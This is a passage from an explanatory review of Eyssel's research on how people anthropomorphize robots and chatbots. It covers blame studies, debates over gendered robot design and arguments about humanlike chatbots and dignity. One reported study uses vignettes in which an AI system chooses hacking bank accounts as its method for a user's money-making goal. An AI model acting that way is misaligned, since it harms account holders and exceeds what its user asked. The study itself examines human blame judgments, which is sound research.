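None of these experiments by Eyssel and her colleagues tested whom people blame when a machine makes a mistake. The punishment experiment comes closest, since participants responded to the robot's wrong answers by restricting its energy. But this was feedback in a learning task, and the researchers did not ask whether the robot was responsible for its errors. Punishment is also a poor measure of blame. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, people watched or met a robot that admitted wrongdoing, and the online studies linked punishment more to the robot's perceived lack of emotional capacity than to its perceived agency.

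Other researchers have studied responsibility directly. Kawai and colleagues had 48 Japanese participants play a game with a human, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either "I want more" or to give way. If only one player asked for more, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything.

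The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, a total that the partner's choices made nearly impossible to reach. Every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order, so someone who asked for more in every round would have ended up with 340 yen. Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the disappointing result.

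Participants did not hold the human, the robot and the computer responsible to significantly different degrees. But those who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43), although perceived agency usually goes with more blame. Those who saw more experience in the robot held it more responsible (0.34). The researchers found no such significant correlations for the computer.

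Kawai and colleagues attribute the agency result to uncertainty about who had caused the loss. When people know that a robot is at fault, its agency may make it seem more blameworthy. When they do not know who is at fault, a robot that seems able to plan and remember also seems less likely to have made the mistake, so they suspect themselves. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not vary how much mind the robot seemed to have, and Japanese participants may be especially inclined to blame themselves for failure. If the same happens with chatbots, users who get a bad answer from a system that seems clever may think they asked the question badly.

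When people know exactly what the machine did, autonomy has a clearer effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about a user and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied who chose the goal and who chose the method. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

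| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose to make money; the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but giving it a goal of its own did not increase blame further. Even the AI that only followed orders received a blame score of 47. Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's actions but didn't measure how much mind participants saw in it, so the results concern autonomy more directly than anthropomorphism. However, they cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who perceived more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

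People treated the AI differently from a human in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even where the human only carried out the AI's order. When the story included the AI's developer, participants gave the developer a large causal role and lowered their ratings of the user's role, but not of the AI's.

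*Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that seeing too much agency in an AI can encourage its users to offload responsibility onto it, for instance by saying that "the system decided". Whether the people involved then get too little blame depends partly on whether blaming the machine reduces the blame placed on them. It must do so for legal fault, for example, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

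Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one case, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

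In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the deploying company. Even a small shift can cost the victim all compensation under contributory negligence, a rule that denies compensation to a victim who is at all at fault. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the AI and none to the victim. If the juror then moves half of the AI's share to the victim, a court that deducts the victim's share would award $95,000, while a court that applies contributory negligence would award nothing.

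## How is her work used in the dispute over humanlike robots and chatbots?

People who argue about how much machines should look and sound like humans often draw on Eyssel's findings, most directly in arguments about gender. In 2012, she and Frank Hegel found that a robot's hair length changed which traits and jobs people assigned to it. They asked whether designers should use gender stereotypes to make robots easier to deal with or build robots that defy them. Others want designers to remove gender cues altogether.

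### Matching, defying or removing gender

The practical case for matching the stereotype is that a robot that fits people's expectations might put them at ease, help them make fewer mistakes and sell better. The experiments give this little support. The robot's gender made no significant difference to people's errors in the sorting task, and Grassini and Guidi found no effect on trust. A manufacturer may still care that people think masculine robots are better suited to masculine tasks, but this doesn't show that anyone would find the robots easier to use.

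Schiebinger (2019), a historian of science at Stanford, argues for defying stereotypes in *The Robots are Coming! But Should They be Gendered?* She fears a "vicious circle" in which people treat robots as they treat other people, and then treat other people as they treat robots. Designers who build today's stereotypes into hardware would help preserve them, especially among children. She lists at least six ways to avoid this, including challenging stereotypes, letting users choose a robot's features, and giving robots their own identities outside human categories.

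Schiebinger's argument requires both that people apply human stereotypes to robots and that meeting a stereotyped robot changes how they later treat women or men. Eyssel's experiments support the first claim but did not test the second.

Schiebinger also directs Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project that advises researchers and developers. The project's *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots* recommends that developers check whether a robot's features reinforce stereotypes, and lists features that can lead people to see it as male or female. It cites Eyssel's work several times, sometimes for more than the experiments showed. For example, it uses the sorting study as separate evidence about names and about voices, but the robot's name and voice changed together in that study, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

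The guidance also cites Eyssel and Hegel for the idea that putting robots in stereotyped jobs, "such as a male-voiced robot for security", could make people gender them. Their experiment varied the robot's appearance, not its voice, and tested the reverse effect, whether a gendered appearance changes which jobs seem suitable for the robot. *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021) cites the same experiment more accurately, for the point that a robot's gendered appearance triggers stereotypes.

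Gendered Innovations is not a wholly independent source on Eyssel's research. According to Bielefeld University, she and Schiebinger wrote the 2019 *Nature* article "Sex and gender analysis improves science and engineering" with three others.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, wants robots to have no gender. In Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016), he starts from a principle he helped draft, that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and their machine nature should be transparent. He argues that robots cannot have a gender in any meaningful sense, so the only reason to give them gender cues is to make people believe they have one. He counts everyone as vulnerable because everyone reacts to these cues, even on an obviously mechanical robot. He also worries that a humanlike body leads people to expect humanlike intelligence, and that sexualized robots will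 deepen the objectification of women.

Eyssel's results fit Winfield's claim that people react to gender cues. But someone can associate a long-haired robot with warmth while knowing that it is a machine, so the reaction alone does not show that the designer deceived anyone. Designers may also have other motives, such as making the robot easier to use, even if the evidence that gender helps with this is weak.

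Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, shares Winfield's concerns but thinks he underestimates the problem. In Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020), she argues that people usually take a robot without gender markers to be male, so leaving them out does not make it neutral. Schiebinger reports the same tendency. The gender people see also varies by culture. SoftBank calls its childlike robot Pepper gender neutral, but Keay has found that Americans tend to see it as a female helper, while people in Asia tend to see it as a boy.

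Her preferred model is Relay, a delivery robot with a neutral name that beeps instead of speaking. She doubts many companies will follow it, because they can make money from stereotypes, and a software update cannot change a robot's body. Names and voices in software are easier to change. Reese (2023), writing for Stanford's business school, notes that Apple had given Siri a gender-neutral option the year before.

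Eyssel herself later questioned whether robots lack a sex, in a 2023 article with the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Eliana Horn that Bielefeld University lists as "Do Robots Have Sex? A Prolegomenon". On one influential view, being male or female means being treated as male or female by other people, so robots that people treat this way have a sex just as humans do. On another view, sex depends on the body, but this might not exclude robots either, since people who cannot reproduce still have a sex, and we readily say that robots have eyes and hands. If having a sex requires an inner sense of being male or female, robots without experiences have no sex, but human infants may not have one either.

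The article leaves open whether a robot can be female, but the answer affects Winfield's argument. Encouraging people to think a robot is female is deceptive if it cannot be, whereas if it can, the designer says nothing false, although the choice could still manipulate users. Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel also separate the claim that gendered robots will make people more sexist, which needs evidence, from the claim that stereotyping is wrong in itself. They think choosing between exploiting, subverting and removing gender cues requires first deciding what role gender should play in society. They also want researchers to move beyond pictures and videos and study real robots in everyday use, which several of Eyssel's own studies did not do.

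### Eyssel on the ethics of social robots

Eyssel has been more cautious about humanlike design than many people in this dispute. In *Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2020) review other researchers' arguments. They see benefits in care, where robots can relieve staff, monitor people's health and keep them company. They also discuss dangers, including discrimination, deception, and the use of robots to replace human contact, but do not measure how often these harms occur.

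They report criticism of "overly feminized" robots and endorse design principles that include avoiding racist, sexist and ableist designs. This suggests that by 2020 Eyssel leaned against exploiting stereotypes, which she and Hegel had raised as an option eight years earlier.

Wullenkord and Eyssel review work by researchers who object to any robot that simulates friendship and by others who accept the simulation if it makes the user feel better. They suggest judging each case by whether the behavior really deceives and, if so, whether the deception is necessary or good for the person. This leaves open who should decide for someone with dementia, who may be unable to consent to a robot's company.

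They also cite Riek and Howard's warning that people will bond to some extent with a care robot whatever it looks like. Patients may then be worse off than before if a research project ends and the robots are taken away. If this is right, removing a robot's face would not prevent attachment, and a company that withdraws a companion chatbot could cause a similar loss.

### Separating the design from the response

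Wullenkord, Lacroix and Eyssel's handbook chapter, *Anthropomorphism and Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), distinguishes anthropomorphism from "anthropomorphization". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, use "anthropomorphization" for what a maker or writer does, such as giving a product humanlike features or describing it in humanlike words. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, build a whole framework on this kind of distinction. They cross the designer's intention with the user's response:

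| | People attribute human traits | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed to be humanlike** | Aligned anthropomorphism | Humanlike design misalignment |
| **Not designed to be humanlike** | Emergent anthropomorphism | Appropriate non-human interpretation |

People's first response to a humanlike robot can change. If a robot with humanlike eyes backs away when someone approaches, one person may think it is frightened and another that it is being polite. What the robot does next will strengthen or weaken either impression.

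Phillips and de Visser think it may be too difficult to stop people from anthropomorphizing, and would rather have designers control which human traits people see in a robot. They cite evidence that a robot's facial features lead people to credit it with feelings, social understanding and moral judgment, while arms and legs suggest physical abilities. A hospital might choose a robot without the facial features that could make patients mistake it for a moral decision-maker.

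The framework helps determine whether a design worked as planned, but "aligned" does not mean that users are right about the machine. If a company wants its companion chatbot to seem loving and a user concludes that it loves them, the result is aligned anthropomorphism. Sony's robot dog Aibo, the example of an appropriate non-human interpretation, has a similar problem. People often treat it as a pet, as Sony intended, but it is not an animal. Someone worried about deception would need to compare the user's beliefs with what the system can do.

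Phillips and de Visser cite Eyssel's experiments on voice, group membership and unpredictability as support for the three-factor theory. They say that a humanlike voice and perceived in-group membership can induce anthropomorphism by bringing people's knowledge of themselves to mind. This claim is somewhat stronger than the results allow. The humanlike voice had its effect when it matched the listener's own gender. The experiment with Armin and Arman had no neutral robot for comparison, so it cannot show that the German name induced anthropomorphism. Phillips and de Visser are more cautious about the unpredictability experiment, citing it to show that uncertainty can influence anthropomorphism, but they leave out that the effect appeared in people who expected to meet the robot.

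They also cite the paper on Flobi, the robot head Eyssel helped design, among studies of robots that look very different but have all been called "humanlike", "humanoid" or "anthropomorphic". The citation is fair, and the variety among these robots is a reason to be careful when generalizing from Flobi to other machines.

### Do humanlike chatbots offend their users' dignity?

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, the philosophers van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) object to humanlike chatbots because of what people do to themselves by using them. They build on Stephen Darwall's account of dignity. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, without having to persuade him or appeal to his kindness, because as a member of the moral community you have the authority to make the demand. By making it you also recognize his standing, since only a moral agent can understand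 such a demand and act on it.

Recognition therefore has to be mutual, and a chatbot cannot return it. Someone who treats a chatbot as a moral equal gives it an authority over them that they do not have over it. Van der Rijt and colleagues see this as a form of submission, and so as a failure of self-respect. They compare it to the legend that Caligula tried to make his horse a consul, which would have forced Roman senators to heed its "advice".

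How serious the offense is depends on the use:

- **Information and routine tasks.** Asking for the weather forecast is harmless. Asking which sources on the Middle East are most reliable is already doubtful, because it presupposes that the chatbot can judge reliability.
- **Customer service.** A chatbot can rebook a flight without offending anyone. But someone who complains wants a sincere acknowledgment as well as a refund, and a chatbot can only imitate one.
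- **Advice.** People who give advice recognize the other person's needs and take some responsibility if it turns out badly. A chatbot can do neither.
- **Companionship.** This is the worst case, because the whole point is to simulate friendship or love.

The weak point is the step from humanlike conversation to treating the chatbot as an equal. People may say "please" to a chatbot out of habit, without granting it any authority. They can also ask it for reliable sources as they would consult a ranking, expecting only a useful result. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that thanking a toaster is harmless, but think the case changes when companies and public authorities leave people little choice but to deal with a chatbot. That is a good reason to object to the pressure, but it is less clear that a customer who gives in has failed in self-respect.

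They do not cite Eyssel, and rely on other research for the claim that people anthropomorphize chatbots. Her group's results would support their argument only in part. Even after reading that a robot could think and feel, people credited it with only modest mental capacities. Bartneck and Keijsers also describe interviews by other researchers in which few teenagers objected to owning and selling a robot, which suggests that most did not regard it as an equal. Users of companion chatbots may regard them differently, and van der Rijt and colleagues cite research in which some users described deep attachments.

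Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that designers should not make chatbots imitate people, whereas Phillips and de Visser want designers to adjust the imitation to the setting. Van der Rijt's group disagrees with Wullenkord and Eyssel about whether benefits can justify the imitation. If each case is judged by what is good for the user, a trial showing that companion chatbots relieve loneliness would count in favor of these chatbots. It would not change the minds of van der Rijt and colleagues, because they regard putting one's interests above one's dignity as a clear failure of self-respect.

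### From robots to language models

Nearly all of Eyssel's evidence comes from robots, while most of the chatbots in this dispute have no body. Her group's study of Cleverbot is an exception, but it found only a correlation and used an older kind of chatbot.

Some of her cues apply easily to chatbots, which can have a name, a voice or a stated country of origin. Others, such as hair and shoulders, are irrelevant to a system that only produces text. The humanlike cues of such a system are in its language. Van der Rijt and colleagues point to the word "I" and to phrases such as "I think that" and "I'm sorry", which they trace to the chatbot's training and possibly to hidden instructions from its developer.

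This makes a chatbot hard to place in Phillips and de Visser's framework, which depends on what the designer intended. Suppose a chatbot apologizes because people apologize in the text it was trained on. The user reads the same apology whatever the developer intended. It is humanlike design if the developer wanted the chatbot to sound human. But if the developer merely failed to remove it, a user who sees remorse in it is showing emergent anthropomorphism.

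Speech may also raise expectations of competence. Keay reports that in early tests by Savioke, the company behind Relay, people expected a talking robot to answer questions and to perform better than one that beeped. If that holds for software, people could have high expectations of a chatbot even if it has no face.

Inie and colleagues tested the effect of humanlike language in descriptions of AI products. Their 954 participants chose from pairs of fictional products, such as two tutoring apps or two shopping assistants. One description in each pair used humanlike wording and the other avoided it, and the researchers randomly varied which product got the humanlike wording. Some participants chose the product they would trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some made both choices.

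Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the humanlike description. In the first of the two studies, however, people slightly favored the humanlike version when it described the product as a thinker that might "know", "believe" or "decide" things. They chose it for their own use 57% of the time and for better output 55% of the time, where 50% would mean that the wording made no difference. Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product type and kind of wording mattered more than humanlike wording itself.

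This is evidence against a general rule that humanlike descriptions make people trust AI. But the participants never used the products, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have relied too much on the products. The experiment also varied how someone else described a system, whereas chatbot users respond to how the system itself talks.

Another difference is that Eyssel's participants usually saw a robot for minutes, while someone may talk to a chatbot for months. Phillips and de Visser expect familiarity and a better understanding of how robots work to weaken anthropomorphism in many people. The effectance part of the three-factor theory supports this expectation, because users have less reason to attribute a mind to a system once it becomes predictable. But according to van der Rijt and colleagues, research on companion chatbots describes users who began as sceptics and later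 became deeply attached. Those users had chosen a companion product and kept using it, so they may not be typical. First impressions could therefore overstate how humanlike most people eventually believe these systems to be, and understate it for the most devoted users.

A chatbot can also describe itself, which the robots in Eyssel's experiments generally did not do. Reese notes that ChatGPT and Google's Bard each answered "I do not have a gender" when asked. On the two-stage account of mind perception, such an answer should correct what users believe on reflection but may do little to change their automatic impression. In Keijsers and colleagues' experiments, people who were told that a robot only appeared to have feelings condemned its mistreatment slightly less, but that explanation came from the researchers. A chatbot's denial is in the first person, which is itself one of the cues behind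 the impression it is supposed to correct. Some companies also encourage that impression. Replika, for example, advertises its chatbot as a companion for anyone who needs "an empathetic friend".
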